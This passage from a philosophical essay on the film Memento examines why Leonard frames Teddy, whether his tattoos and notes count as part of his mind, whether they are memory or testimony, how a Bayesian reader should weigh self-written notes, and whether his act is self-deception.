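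If Leonard had mainly wanted to keep looking, he could have burned the photographs and stopped there. Instead he records Teddy's licence number, which is about the easiest lead to follow, and the hunt is over in two days. During the same drive he imagines having the "I've done it" tattoo, so at least part of him wants to finish. He will forget killing Teddy too and can then start again, but almost any John G would have made that possible, so his choice of Teddy still needs explaining.

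According to Slate, Leonard can't accept what Teddy has told him about his wife's death and decides to cover it up by killing Teddy. The voice-over supports this fairly directly when Leonard asks whether he can let himself forget what Teddy has told him and what Teddy made him do. His amnesia would erase both within minutes if nothing reminded him. But the photographs could make him wonder again, and Teddy could tell him again, so he destroys the photographs at once and arranges to kill Teddy.

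A wish to escape guilt also explains why Leonard doesn't write down his real grievance. To do so honestly, he would have to write that Teddy tricked him into killing Jimmy, and he would then have to live with that after every reset. Shooting Teddy immediately would also be hard, because Leonard has just told himself that he is not a killer, only someone who wanted to make things right. He would know that he wasn't doing it for his wife, but in two days he will have forgotten this and will be able to shoot Teddy with a clear conscience.

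There is also a practical reason, which suggests that Kania is wrong to think the honest note is more secure. Leonard doesn't kill everyone he has something against. He tells Natalie that he won't kill for money, and when he believes Dodd has beaten her, he only runs Dodd out of town. *The Philosophy of Fact 6* notes this difference and argues that Leonard kills only men he has cast as John G. If he had read that Teddy was a crook who used him, he might have treated Teddy much as he treated Dodd. His tattoos already tell him to find John G and kill him, so casting Teddy as John G is the surest way to have him killed.

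Anger best explains why Leonard chooses Teddy, and guilt best explains why he lies to himself about the reason. His need for a purpose probably matters less than Teddy thinks, at least in this scene.

### The missing pages of the police file

Leonard may have done something like this before. In a passage quoted in Shmoop's *Memento Manipulation Quotes*, he says that pages are missing from his copy of the police file on the attack, that he has been trying to log them all, and that he doesn't know why other parts are crossed out. In scene A, Teddy says that he gave Leonard the complete file, and that Leonard took out twelve pages himself to create a puzzle he could never solve.

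If this is true, Leonard had already destroyed evidence to mislead his later self, and did so to keep the hunt going. Purpose would then be a stronger motive in his life overall than it appears in scene A. Klein presumes that the missing pages would have revealed that Catherine survived the attack. If so, Leonard could also have removed them out of guilt.

The claim that Leonard removed the pages rests on Teddy's word, however. *The Philosophy of Fact 6* accepts it as fact, and one of Klein's readers argued that doing so would fit the way Leonard tricks himself into killing Teddy. It would fit what we know of Teddy just as well if he had removed them himself. He says he supplied the file, and he had a good reason to supply an incomplete one, since the less Leonard knew about the case, the easier it would be to persuade him that some drug dealer was John G. Another reader suggested this to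 Klein. Teddy denies it, but he does so while trying to win over Leonard, who has just hit him.

The film shows Leonard burning the photographs, but it never shows anyone removing the pages from the file. The missing pages are also easier to detect, since Leonard can see the gaps in the file and keeps a list of them. He has no way of noticing that two photographs are missing from his pocket.

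## Why the later Leonard trusts what he reads

When Leonard compares Teddy's driving licence with his tattoos on the third day, he checks whether the details match but not whether the tattoos are true. Most people treat their own memories the same way. Some philosophers take the similarity further and argue that records like Leonard's can literally be part of a person's mind.

### Otto's notebook

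The best-known argument for this view is in *The extended mind*, where Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address there and goes to the museum too.

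Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she tried to remember it, just as people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the address was there whenever he needed it and guided his actions as Inga's memory guided hers. His information was outside his head, but ruling it out as a belief for that reason alone would assume the point in dispute.

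This rests on what Clark later calls the parity principle. It holds that if something outside the head helps a person with a task, and we would readily call it part of their thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of their thinking. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with the game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same job, we would count it as thinking, so Clark and Chalmers think we should count pressing the button too.

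Clark later defended the theory in *Memento's Revenge*, a paper named after the film. He says the most common objection is still that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address itself when he looks. Clark answers that we could describe Inga in the same roundabout way, as believing only that her memory contains the address. We don't, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto is just as used to his notebook.

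Another objection is that Otto has to look at something and Inga doesn't. Clark and Chalmers reply that the Terminator, the robot in the film of that name, sees the information he recalls displayed in front of his eyes, yet he still remembers it.

The theory has an odd result for Leonard. If Otto has a belief about the address before he looks it up, then Leonard can believe that his wife's killer drives a car with a certain licence number even while he is having lunch with the car's owner and can't recall the number.

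### Which of Leonard's records would count

Clark and Chalmers do not think that everything a person can look up is part of that person's mind. Clark gives three conditions:

1. The record is reliably available, and the person typically uses it. Otto always has his notebook and won't say he doesn't know something until he has checked it.
2. The person accepts what it says more or less automatically, as they would a clear memory. This is *automatic endorsement*.
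3. The person can get at the information easily when they need it.

In Clark's view, Otto's notebook meets the conditions for extended memory, but a book in a home library does not. Google on a phone also falls short, because it fails the second condition. Smart is inclined to count Leonard's photographs, notes and tattoos together as an extended memory, but they do not all meet the conditions equally well.

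Leonard always has his tattoos with him. Clark and Chalmers concede that Otto can't take his notebook into the shower, but Leonard can read his tattoos most easily there. He also accepts them without question, partly because several begin with the word "Fact". But he doesn't always consult them, as his phone calls show. The tattoo on his hand about Sammy Jankis therefore has a better claim to be part of his memory than the ones under his clothes, which he may not see for hours.

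Leonard consults his photographs out of habit, and he can get at them easily as long as he carries only a few. It is less clear whether he automatically endorses what he reads on them. He scrutinizes them to some degree when he crosses out the warning about Natalie because of the caption on Teddy's photograph, but people also reject one memory because it conflicts with another. More importantly, he doesn't ask where either caption came from.

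Loose notes have a weak claim to count as part of Leonard's memory. He doesn't find the note about meeting Natalie until after lunch on the third day, and it would be strange to say that he believed all through lunch that he had an appointment. He is also warier of paper and usually checks the handwriting, so he isn't treating the notes quite like memories. The police file has an even weaker claim, since it is much like Clark's library book.

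So there is no single answer for the whole system, and the theory doesn't require one. Clark and Chalmers expect "belief" to apply less clearly the more a case differs from Otto's, and they accept that some intermediate cases may have no definite answer.

Clark leaves Leonard's case undecided. He begins with a scene where another character shouts that Leonard doesn't know anything and won't remember the conversation in ten minutes. Leonard thinks he does learn new things, and Clark asks which of them is right. At the end of the paper, he asks whether Leonard really gains a belief with each new tattoo, and answers, "Better wait for the sequel." He could have said more firmly that the older tattoos count as beliefs, at least the ones Leonard sees often. Fact 6, the tattoo of Teddy's licence number, is a harder case.

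### Does Leonard already believe Fact 6?

A record doesn't have to be accurate to count as a belief. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote by mistake that the museum was on 51st Street. They say the twin falsely believes it is on 51st Street.

Kania similarly argues that Leonard's records could be part of his mind even if they are as faulty as his brain, because a person's memory is still part of his mind when it malfunctions. Kania adds that the system's reliability is a big question. But Clark's three conditions don't require the records to be true. The first requires only that they be there when Leonard needs them.

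The harder problem with Fact 6 is that Leonard didn't believe it when he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers mention, as a fourth feature of Otto's notebook, that Otto consciously accepted each piece of information at some point and wrote it down for that reason. They aren't sure that this is necessary, because people may be able to acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark leaves this feature out of his later list.

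For Fact 6, when Leonard comes to believe that the number is the killer's depends on whether belief requires the fourth feature, past acceptance. He accepted that the number was on Teddy's car, but he never accepted that it was on the killer's. If past acceptance is necessary, he doesn't believe the number is the killer's until he reads the tattoo and takes it that way. If it isn't, he acquires the belief earlier, once he forgets why he wanted the tattoo. Before then he would not have endorsed it, because he knew what the tattoo was for, but afterwards he would, although the tattoo is the same.

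Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that a tamperer had put in his notebook, but they decline to answer. It seems better to require that the person accepted the entry at some point in the past. Otherwise, Leonard could give himself almost any belief by writing it down and waiting a quarter of an hour.

### When the saboteur is the owner

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects to the extended mind because other people have access to things like notebooks. Clark quotes him as saying that such tools operate in a "common and often contested" space. Sterelny argues that information within the body needs little checking because it passes between parts that evolved to cooperate. But other creatures benefit from hiding or creating false appearances, so a cat crossing a lawn stops and looks hard even when the way seems clear, and people check whether what they hear is consistent.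 Otto has to read his notebook with his eyes, so what he reads is open to the same kind of deception.

Clark agrees about the danger, but he doesn't think people guard against it all the time. In experiments on change blindness, viewers often miss large changes in a film clip while attending to something else. Clark argues that the brain relies on the scene itself to store information, because scenes rarely change this way and remembering everything would be inefficient. He therefore suggests looking at how much people actually protect themselves: "The lower the defenses, the closer we approximate to an internal flow." If Otto noticed that someone was altering his notebook and started double-checking it, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. Similarly, a man who suspects that aliens are inserting thoughts into his head becomes wary of his own thoughts.

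Sterelny could reply that it matters more whether Otto is open to deception than whether he worries about it. Clark anticipates this and points out that no source of information is completely safe. An alien could interfere with the connections in someone's brain, and psychologists already know how to produce false memories. He thinks what counts is the normal level of risk, and that people's checking habits are a good guide to it. If Otto doesn't worry about forged entries, perhaps his notebook is as secure as it needs to be.

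Leonard takes precautions, but the handwriting test protects him only from other people. According to Clark, the records in Leonard's own handwriting are so much like memories because he isn't suspicious of them. This lack of suspicion also allows him to mislead his later self. If a stranger had told him the killer's license plate number, he would presumably have asked how the stranger knew.

This undermines Clark's suggestion that people who don't check probably don't need to, though it doesn't refute his view of what belongs to the mind, because a mind can contain false information. Habits of checking are a good guide to risk only if people find out when they have been fooled. Otto's twin will arrive at 51st Street, see that there is no museum, and correct his notebook, but Leonard shoots Teddy and never learns that he was wrong. As Kania says, the amnesia that the system is supposed to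 make up for also makes it fatally unreliable.

Sterelny's objection doesn't fit the case perfectly either, because he is worried about other agents, and nobody else secretly tattoos Leonard. The important difference from ordinary memory is that Leonard can edit his records whenever he likes. Hopkins, in *‘Remember Leonard Shelby.’ Memento and the double life of memory*, describes Leonard in scene A as deliberately remembering something he knows to be false and deliberately forgetting something he knows to be true. People can't do either directly, although Hopkins thinks they can reach the same result by slower means. An ordinary man as angry as Leonard might want to believe that Teddy was the killer, but he couldn't simply decide to remember it.

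Written records are more stable than memories, as Leonard says at lunch. Clark uses the same example, the colour of a car. A clever experimenter might change what Otto remembers about a car in an accident, but the same trick wouldn't change what he had written in his notebook. But a false entry is just as stable as a true one. Leonard forgets within minutes why he chose Teddy's number, while the number stays on his thigh.

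### Levine's explanation

The philosopher Joseph Levine gives a different explanation of why Leonard's system of records fails in "Leonard's System", a chapter in the collection that Kania edited. Kania summarises it as an argument from the architecture of the mind, in which a central processor is connected to a number of modules that have their own tasks and are isolated from one another. Levine argues that this explains the failure better than the main rival theories do, including the theory that Leonard's mementos are part of his mind.

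Part of the mind can be isolated from the rest. In an optical illusion, for example, two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. If ordinary memory is partly isolated in the same way, wanting Teddy to be guilty won't by itself produce a memory of his guilt. Leonard's records lack this protection because he decides what he wants before he decides what to write. When he reads them later, he has to work out what they mean by ordinary reasoning, from whatever evidence his earlier self chose to leave him.

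The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raise a related objection, that notebooks and photo albums work too differently from biological memory to belong in the same category. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best, and a notebook has no such tendency. Clark replies that he never claimed the mechanisms were alike. He cares that the information guides reasoning and behaviour in the same way, and he suspects that the mechanisms inside the head differ just as much from one another.

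That may be a good defence of the extended mind, but it doesn't explain why Leonard's system fails. Levine's approach does better, because looking at who controls the entries makes it easier to understand how a false one got in. Automatic endorsement then explains why Leonard doesn't question it. The two explanations are compatible, even if Levine offers his as a rival. As Kania's point about faulty memory implies, the system can fail for Levine's reasons and still be part of Leonard's mind.

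### A memory or someone's word?

The theories so far are mostly about how Leonard treats his records. Whether he is right to treat them that way is a separate question. It might be right for him to trust a note from his earlier self as he trusts his memory, or only as he would trust another person's word, which philosophers call testimony.

Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* (2015), argues that a note is testimony but ordinary memory is not. He describes a detective who concludes from some clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and later tells the chief of police without going back over the clues. The detective's belief still rests on the clues, because he has them in memory. The chief doesn't know what they were, so his belief rests on his reasons for trusting the detective. Years later, after forgetting both the clues and his conclusion, the detective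 reads in his old diary that it was Plum. Barnett thinks the detective is now in the same position as the chief.

Barnett uses an example he calls "Two Entries" to test the objection that the diary is different because the detective wrote it himself, so any mistake in it is his own fault. In the example, someone records two beliefs in a diary, one held for good reasons and the other for bad reasons. After forgetting all about it, they read the two conclusions but not the reasons. If the original reasons still mattered, this person could be justified in believing the first entry and not the second. But they have no grounds for treating the two differently, so it would be irrational to accept one and doubt the other. Barnett thinks ordinary memory is different because people who still remember their bad reasons can see that they are bad and give up the belief.

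Leonard's tattoos closely resemble this example. He put Facts 1 to 5 on his body because he believed them, and Fact 6 because he wanted to deceive himself. He can't tell them apart when he reads them, so on Barnett's account he is no less justified in believing Fact 6 than the others. This gives Fact 6 little support, because his justification for believing any of them depends on what reason he has to think their writer was reliable and sincere.

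The best reason to treat Leonard's records as testimony is that they can be lies. A memory can be wrong, but it can't be a lie, because nobody chose to state it. Somebody chose to write each of Leonard's notes, and may have meant to mislead the reader. Leonard worries about this when someone else is the writer, but he should also worry about it when he wrote the note himself.

Barnett doubts that Otto's notebook is part of Otto's mind, but he also considers what would follow if it were. In Barnett's version, Otto hears about the museum from a trusted source and writes down the address and who told him. If the notebook counts as memory, Otto believes the address because the source told him, even when he doesn't look up the source's name. Otherwise, he believes it because he read it in his notebook.

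This implies, surprisingly, that treating Leonard's records as part of his mind makes his belief about Teddy harder to justify. If Fact 6 is testimony, he has at least some reason to believe it, because he apparently thought it important enough to tattoo on himself. If it is memory, he should have whatever reason he had at the start, and he had none. Barnett leaves open what to say about people who have forgotten their evidence, but Leonard never had any evidence against Teddy.

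Philosophers disagree about where Barnett draws the line between memory and testimony. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, agrees that the two differ but argues for it in another way. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, although he can't remember learning it. He thinks the fact itself has been part of his evidence ever since he learned it, and that he doesn't have to infer it from how his memory seems to him now. This argument applies only to things a person once knew, so it would not help Leonard with Fact 6.

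Weatherson discusses a puzzle closer to Leonard's situation. A traveller called Hugh goes to Shangri La by a mountain path. He knows that if he had come by sea, the guardians would have replaced his memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains. They leave his real memory alone, but many philosophers think he should stop trusting it, because he would seem to remember the mountains either way. Weatherson rejects the assumption that Hugh has only his present impressions to go on. His reply is plausible for Hugh, who saw the mountains and still remembers them, but much less so for Leonard, who has no memory of writing the words on his thigh and would find the same words there whether he had been honest or not.

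In *Preserving Reasons*, Longworth (2021) challenges the other half of Barnett's view. He argues that testimony can preserve reasons too, so that someone who accepts what they are told can believe it for the same reasons as the speaker. If so, an honest note could give Leonard his earlier self's reasons as well as his word, but Leonard had no reasons to pass on when he wrote Fact 6.

*About Time (and Place and Memory)* moves further from Barnett's view, defending the claim that whether a belief is justified ultimately depends only on what the person is mentally accessing at the time. A healthy person who recalls a conclusion without thinking of the evidence would then be in much the same position as Leonard reading a tattoo on his arm. This describes Leonard's life well but is harder to accept for everyone else. Barnett objects that, on similar theories, a person's reasons for a belief would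 keep changing with whatever they were thinking about.

Barnett is probably right about Leonard, at least. Leonard should treat his notes as another person's word, though his earlier self is an unusual witness. The earlier Leonard normally wants the same things as the later one and knows what he will need. But he also knows what the later Leonard will fail to check, and the later Leonard can't ask him any questions.

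If Leonard took this advice and questioned his notes as he would a witness, they would no longer count as part of his mind, because Clark's second condition contrasts memory with other people's opinions. He would also find it hard to get anything done, because he would have to question them again after every reset.

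## How much a self-written note should be believed

If Leonard ought to treat his notes as another person's word, he still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Barnett thinks that people's confidence in something should match the strength of their reasons for it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to calculate how confident to be.

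### Bayes' rule and Fact 6

The rule combines how likely a claim was before the evidence arrived with how much more often such evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. Let K stand for "Teddy is the killer" and N for "Leonard has a note presenting Teddy's licence number as the killer's". Then:

P(K | N) = P(N | K) × P(K) / [P(N | K) × P(K) + P(N | not K) × P(not K)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(K | N) is the chance that Teddy is the killer, given the note. P(K), the prior, is that chance before Leonard takes the note into account.

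The film supplies no figures, so the ones that follow are pure invention. Suppose the prior is 0.02, which already allows for Teddy's being a white man called John G. Suppose also that if Teddy were the killer, there would be a 0.9 chance of Leonard's having such a note. That leaves the question of how often he would have one about an innocent Teddy. If the writer is honest and makes this mistake 1% of the time, the answer is:

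(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.0278 ≈ 0.65

If the writer has a motive to frame Teddy and would do it 20% of the time, the answer is:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.214 ≈ 0.08

Among 10,000 Leonards who each know a Teddy, suppose Teddy is the killer in 200 cases, and 180 of those Leonards have a true note. The other 9,800 would produce 98 false notes if they wrote honestly, or 1,960 if they had a motive to write them. The 180 true notes would be a majority of all the notes in the first case and a small minority in the second.

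The tattoo looks the same in all of these cases, so studying it more closely won't help. The reader's confidence should depend on what he thinks of the writer. Even a one in ten chance that the writer had a motive to mislead him should lower that confidence from 0.65 to about 0.39. With these figures, the note is more likely to be wrong than right once the rate of false notes passes about 1.8%.

It isn't obvious which figure the later Leonard should use, since he has forgotten being angry. As Barnett's diary example implies, Leonard's lie doesn't by itself make it unreasonable for him to believe the note later; he would also need some sign that he had lied.

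Leonard's photograph of Teddy has "Don't believe his lies" on it in Leonard's own handwriting, which suggests that he had something against Teddy when he wrote it. Leonard takes the note as a reason to doubt Teddy, but it is also a reason to doubt anything else he recorded about Teddy, including the licence number.

Leonard even has a reminder to think this way tattooed on his body. Shmoop's *Tattoos* lists "Consider the source", with "Memory is treachery" underneath. It's good advice, but the second line directs his suspicion at memory, and he never seems to consider the source of his tattoos.

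Natalie's search of the vehicle records doesn't change the 0.08. It confirms only that the number belongs to Teddy's car, which the calculation already assumes. The search would produce Teddy's name whether Leonard noted the number because Teddy was the killer or because he wanted to frame him, so both parts of the sum in the formula are multiplied by the same amount. The search is a good test of whether the tattooist misread a digit, since a wrong number would probably have turned up a stranger.

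Leonard is also impressed that the name on the driving licence matches his other tattoos. The match is weak evidence because he picked Teddy partly for being a John G, as anyone who wanted to frame a man as John G would. It would have been striking if he had copied the plate number from a random car.

### What the missing photographs show

The later Leonard can examine Fact 6 but not the two photographs he burned. He can still ask how likely he would be to find a photograph if he had already taken his revenge.

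In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Bénabou and Tirole built a model of self-esteem that also fits this question well. In the model, a person receives either bad news about their ability or no news, which counts as good news. Later they must decide whether to attempt something difficult. They know they will then be tempted to give up too easily, so they may want their later self to forget the bad news and keep trying.

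The later self remembers no bad news and has to work out what that means. Bénabou and Tirole write q for the chance that there was none, and λ (lambda) for the chance that the person remembers bad news if there was any. The chance that there really was no bad news is then:

r = q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)]

For Leonard, the bad news is that he has already killed the man he was looking for and has nothing left to do. So q is the prior chance that he has yet to take his revenge, and λ is the chance that a completed revenge leaves a record that survives. If q is 0.5 and λ is 0.2 (again, invented numbers), then out of 100 Leonards, 50 still have a killer to find, and none of them has a photograph of the killing. The other 50 have finished, but only 10 of them still have the photograph. Of the 90 who find no photograph, 50 still have a killer to find, so r is about 0.56.

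Leonard therefore learns very little from finding no photograph, because he started at 0.5. He would learn much more if his records usually survived. With λ at 0.9, r would be about 0.91. He generally photographs what matters to him, so he has some reason to think he would have a picture if he had killed John G. But this is a good argument only if he can rule out having destroyed the picture.

Bénabou and Tirole also consider readers who don't fully allow for what they may have forgotten. They multiply the (1 − q)(1 − λ) in the formula by a number π, which runs from 0 for a completely naive person to 1 for a fully rational one. With the same figures, a reader with a π of 0.5 would put the chance at about 0.71, and the naive reader would be certain. Leonard behaves much like the naive reader when he finds no photograph and carries on hunting.

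He might also question the 0.5. According to Shmoop, another of his tattoos reads "She is gone", with "Time still passes" underneath. He can't feel how long he has been hunting, but the longer it has been, the more likely it is that he has already succeeded.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can affect what they later recall by disposing of physical records, such as a picture of a former lover. They don't need to be able to erase memories at will. Bénabou and Tirole also assume, for simplicity, that a person who forgets the news forgets the effort of getting rid of it too, which is implausible for most people but true of Leonard.

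The model assumes that memories can be lost but never invented, so it applies to the burnt photographs but not to Fact 6. Leonard needs the earlier calculation for Fact 6.

### Why a reader who knows the writer's motives is hard to fool

Burning the photographs can only take a fully rational reader from knowing that the killer is dead to thinking there is a 0.56 chance that he is still alive. Fabricating a note works no better. If the reader expects fabrication 20% of the time, the note raises his estimate of the chance that Teddy is guilty from 0.02 to 0.08.

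Such a reader still makes mistakes, but they balance out. In the example, 40 Leonards have finished and lost the record, and each puts the chance that the killer is still out there 0.56 too high. The 50 who do have a killer to find each put it 0.44 too low. The errors in each direction total about 22. Bénabou and Tirole make this point when they say that a person who reasons by Bayes' rule "cannot consistently fool himself in the same direction".

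In their model, the two selves also react to each other, and the same person can get stuck in a pattern of either hiding bad news or being honest. If the earlier self usually hides bad news, the later self gives less weight to its absence, so hiding it does less damage and becomes more tempting. If the earlier self is usually honest, the later self trusts a record that contains no bad news. Hiding something could then make him badly overconfident, which the earlier self doesn't want, so he has a reason to stay honest.

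Leonard's later self trusts him because he has the habits of an honest record-keeper. An honest record-keeper would normally avoid making his later self overconfident, but in scene A Leonard is counting on his later self becoming overconfident about Teddy. His later self's trust makes the lie more effective.

It is harder to say how Leonard could learn to be suspicious. Bénabou and Tirole think that someone who keeps suppressing bad news will probably notice the tendency or have it pointed out. *Willpower and personal rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) starts from the observation that people remember their past motives imperfectly and infer them from their actions. Leonard could do this too, but he burned the photographs in scene A and has no record of it. Teddy could tell him, and has, but Leonard's own note warns him not to believe Teddy.

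### What total distrust would cost

Leonard would be wrong to disregard his notes altogether, even Fact 6. In Bayes' rule, disregarding a note means treating it as equally likely to be written whether or not it is true. A note from a writer who fabricates 20% of the time still makes Teddy four times as likely to be the killer as before, although the chance remains small.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can be worse off because they distrust themselves. They compare a person who knows that he hides bad news from himself to "a ruler whose entourage dares not bring him bad news". Such a person can't enjoy good news, because he would have the same impression if the news were bad. Leonard would have a similar problem if he hadn't yet found the killer. He would have destroyed no evidence, but he couldn't convince his later self of that.

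Most people would lose little if they stopped relying on their own notes, because they could check with friends or use what they remember of the period. Leonard's lasting memories stop at the attack. Without his records he wouldn't know where he was staying or whom he had met, and he might have to rediscover his amnesia every fifteen minutes. He would also have to rely on whoever was with him, usually Teddy, Natalie or Burt, which would probably make him easier to exploit than he already is.

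So it makes sense for Leonard to trust his notes until he finds a reason not to. Barnett's account of testimony is compatible with the view that people may presume a source to be sincere and reliable without positive evidence, provided they have no good reason to doubt it. Leonard has good reason to doubt a note that would get somebody killed, but not a note about meeting Natalie for lunch, because it's hard to see why he would have made that up.

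How likely a note must be to be true before Leonard acts on it also depends on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose that acting on a false note does harm C and ignoring a true one does harm D. If p is the chance that the note is true, acting is better when p is greater than C / (C + D). If missing lunch with Natalie is four times as bad as a wasted trip, Leonard should go if the chance is above 0.2. Setting aside whether he should kill anyone, if killing an innocent man is 99 times as bad as letting the murderer live, he should act only if the chance is above 0.99.

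Even the honest writer's note falls far short of that, because it leaves about one chance in three that Teddy is innocent. For a single note to raise the probability of Teddy's guilt from 0.02 to 0.99, Leonard would have to wrongly record fewer than one innocent man in roughly 5,400 as guilty. Nobody who loses his new memories every fifteen minutes takes notes that accurately. Leonard could therefore go on trusting his system for nearly everything and still refuse to kill someone because of it.

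### Would simple safeguards have stopped him?

A safeguard has to be in place before Leonard has a motive to cheat. Bénabou and Tirole make the same point about commitments people make before they receive any news, which work by making it harder for people to deceive themselves afterwards. Suppose Leonard had set better rules when he first designed his system, and Teddy had told him the same things in scene A.

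If every "fact" needed a reason beside it, Leonard could no longer just copy Teddy's licence number. He would have to admit where he got it, leave the reason blank, or invent one. The Fact 6 note contains no outright lie, but an invented reason would be one, and it would give the later Leonard something to check. If the note named a witness, for example, he could look for the witness in the police file.

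A determined writer could get round this rule by writing "from the police file". The file has pages missing, so the later Leonard couldn't show that the number had never been there. The rule would also be useless if he read the tattoo without reading the reason, or if he accepted entries that had none. His skin has little room, but he could write the reason in a notebook and tattoo the page number.

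At the start of their article, Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin on his stricter version of this habit. He immediately noted any fact that went against his general results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. By Darwin's rule, Leonard would have had to write down that Jimmy seemed to say "Sammy", and that Teddy claimed the real John G was dead. Either note would have made the later Leonard hesitate. But nothing would have made Leonard follow this rule in scene A, because he doesn't want to get the right answer, as Darwin did.

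Dating his notes wouldn't have stopped Leonard from doing anything in scene A, but it would have made the result look odd later. His later self would have seen that he had added Fact 6 only two days earlier, on the same day as the warning about Teddy. He might then have wondered how he had suddenly found the killer's licence number, and what Teddy had done that day to annoy him.

Numbering the photographs would help Leonard notice when he had burned some. If the pictures in his pocket went from 11 to 14, he would know that two were missing. But he could hide the gap by renumbering the others, just as he could write false dates. A receipt from the tattoo parlour would be harder to fake, but he could easily throw it away.

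A gap in the records also helps Leonard only if he considers that he may have made it himself, but he assumes other people made the gaps in the police file.

The best protection against Leonard burning his photographs is a copy he can't destroy. If his camera had automatically stored a second copy of each picture somewhere out of his reach, the photographs of Jimmy's body and of himself smiling would have survived. In the model, λ would be close to 1, and finding no picture of a dead John G would be good evidence that there wasn't one.

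The copy has to be automatic, because otherwise Leonard could choose not to make it. Even then, he could change what a surviving picture meant to him. "Wrong man" would be an accurate caption for the photograph of Jimmy, and it would send him straight back to the hunt. A permanent copy also doesn't keep out false entries, as the tattoo of Fact 6 shows.

Bénabou and Tirole suggest that friends and therapists can act as "repositories of facts and feelings" that someone has an incentive to forget. A second person who kept Leonard's records could hold on to the photographs and object to new entries, so this is the only one of the four safeguards that might have stopped him both from burning the photographs and from recording Fact 6.

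It would also be a far better check than Natalie's search. Suppose this person would confirm a true note 90% of the time and a fabricated one only 10% of the time. If they confirmed Fact 6, the chance that Teddy was guilty would rise from 0.08 to about 0.45. If they didn't, it would fall to about 0.01. But they would need to know something about the case independently, because someone who had only heard about it from Leonard would just be repeating what he wrote.

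Leonard already has a second person who could check his notes, Teddy, but he gets around him by writing "Don't believe his lies" on a Polaroid of him. Teddy was a poor choice anyway, since he profited from what Leonard forgot. According to TCM, Leonard says friends in the police department helped him with the file. One of them might have been a better choice, assuming he doesn't just mean Teddy.

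To make this work, Leonard would need a tattoo from before scene A telling him to call a particular person before he acts on any new fact. He couldn't burn a tattoo, and a warning on a photograph might not overrule it. But he answers the phone even though he already has a tattoo telling him never to.

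## Whether Leonard deceives himself

Leonard shoots Teddy because of a false belief that he deliberately gave himself. Philosophers disagree about whether this is self-deception, although it sounds like an obvious case. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, gives a more typical example. Sam's wife has started coming home late, and a friend has seen her at a theatre with a Mr Jones, but Sam still believes that she would never have an affair. He reasons that if she were having one, she would hide it better. Sam is wrong because he wants his wife to be faithful, and this affects how he reads the evidence. Unlike Leonard, he hasn't forged any evidence or forgotten any plan.

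Leonard may also do what Sam does. When Teddy tells him that he killed his wife, Leonard refuses to accept it before his memory resets. That refusal needs a different explanation from the false record he leaves for his later self.

### The two paradoxes

When one person lies to another, the liar knows the truth and the victim doesn't. If self-deception works the same way, one person has to be both liar and victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out two paradoxes that result.

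The static paradox is about the self-deceiver's state of mind. As the deceiver, he believes that something is false, and as the victim, he believes that it is true. Baghramian and Nicholson point out in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception* that it is very strange, but not quite a logical contradiction, to say that a man has two conflicting beliefs. It would be contradictory to say that he believes something and also doesn't believe it. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could hold two conflicting beliefs while thinking about both.

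Some psychologists have tried to show that people hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices, and some denied that a voice was their own while their skin reacted as if they had recognised it. Mele doubts that a skin reaction amounts to a belief. He adds that another team got similar results with the voices of people's acquaintances, so the reaction may show only that a voice is familiar.

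The dynamic paradox is about the process of deceiving oneself. A liar normally needs a plan that the victim doesn't know about, but a man who plans to deceive himself knows the plan. Leonard could hardly come to believe that a license plate number was the killer's while he was copying it from Teddy's car.

### Spreading the deception over time

Both paradoxes assume that the deceiving and the believing happen together. The philosophers Roy Sorensen and José Luis Bermúdez separate them in time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the standard example, an official takes part in something illegal. She destroys the records of it and creates diary entries and emails that make her look innocent, knowing that she will probably forget doing so. When investigators look into the affair a year later, she has forgotten the tampering, so she reads her own forgeries and sincerely believes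 that she wasn't involved.

The official never holds two conflicting beliefs at once, because she loses the true one before she acquires the false one. She also doesn't have to fall for a plan she knows about. According to Baghramian and Nicholson, Bermúdez points out that people can lose sight of an intention while still acting on it. Sorensen calls self-deception a "temporally scattered" event and thinks it looks paradoxical only when people mistake one part of it for the whole.

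Leonard does the same thing faster and more reliably. In scene A he knows the plan and doesn't believe Teddy is guilty. In his motel room on the third day, he believes Teddy is guilty and has forgotten the plan. The official has to hope she will forget within a year, but Leonard can count on forgetting within about 15 minutes.

Some plans of this kind would work even if the planner remembered them. The Encyclopedia describes an atheist who sets out to believe in God because it seems the best bet. He may succeed and still remember how he began, because he can decide that God used even his bad motives to lead him to the truth. Leonard has no such explanation. If he remembered choosing Teddy out of anger, he would also remember that he had no evidence against Teddy.

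Baghramian and Nicholson object that this solution separates the parts of self-deception so widely that it loses what made the subject interesting. A self-deceived person is normally under some strain, because the truth keeps threatening to come back. The official is under no strain when she reads her diary, and neither is Leonard when he compares Teddy's driving licence with his tattoos. The Encyclopedia adds that self-deception often seems to happen at once, as when a philosopher reads a rejection letter full of accurate criticism and still thinks her article is excellent.

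These are good reasons to doubt that most self-deception works like the official's, but they don't rule hers out. The film shows fairly clearly how self-deception like hers could happen.

### Whether a planted record counts

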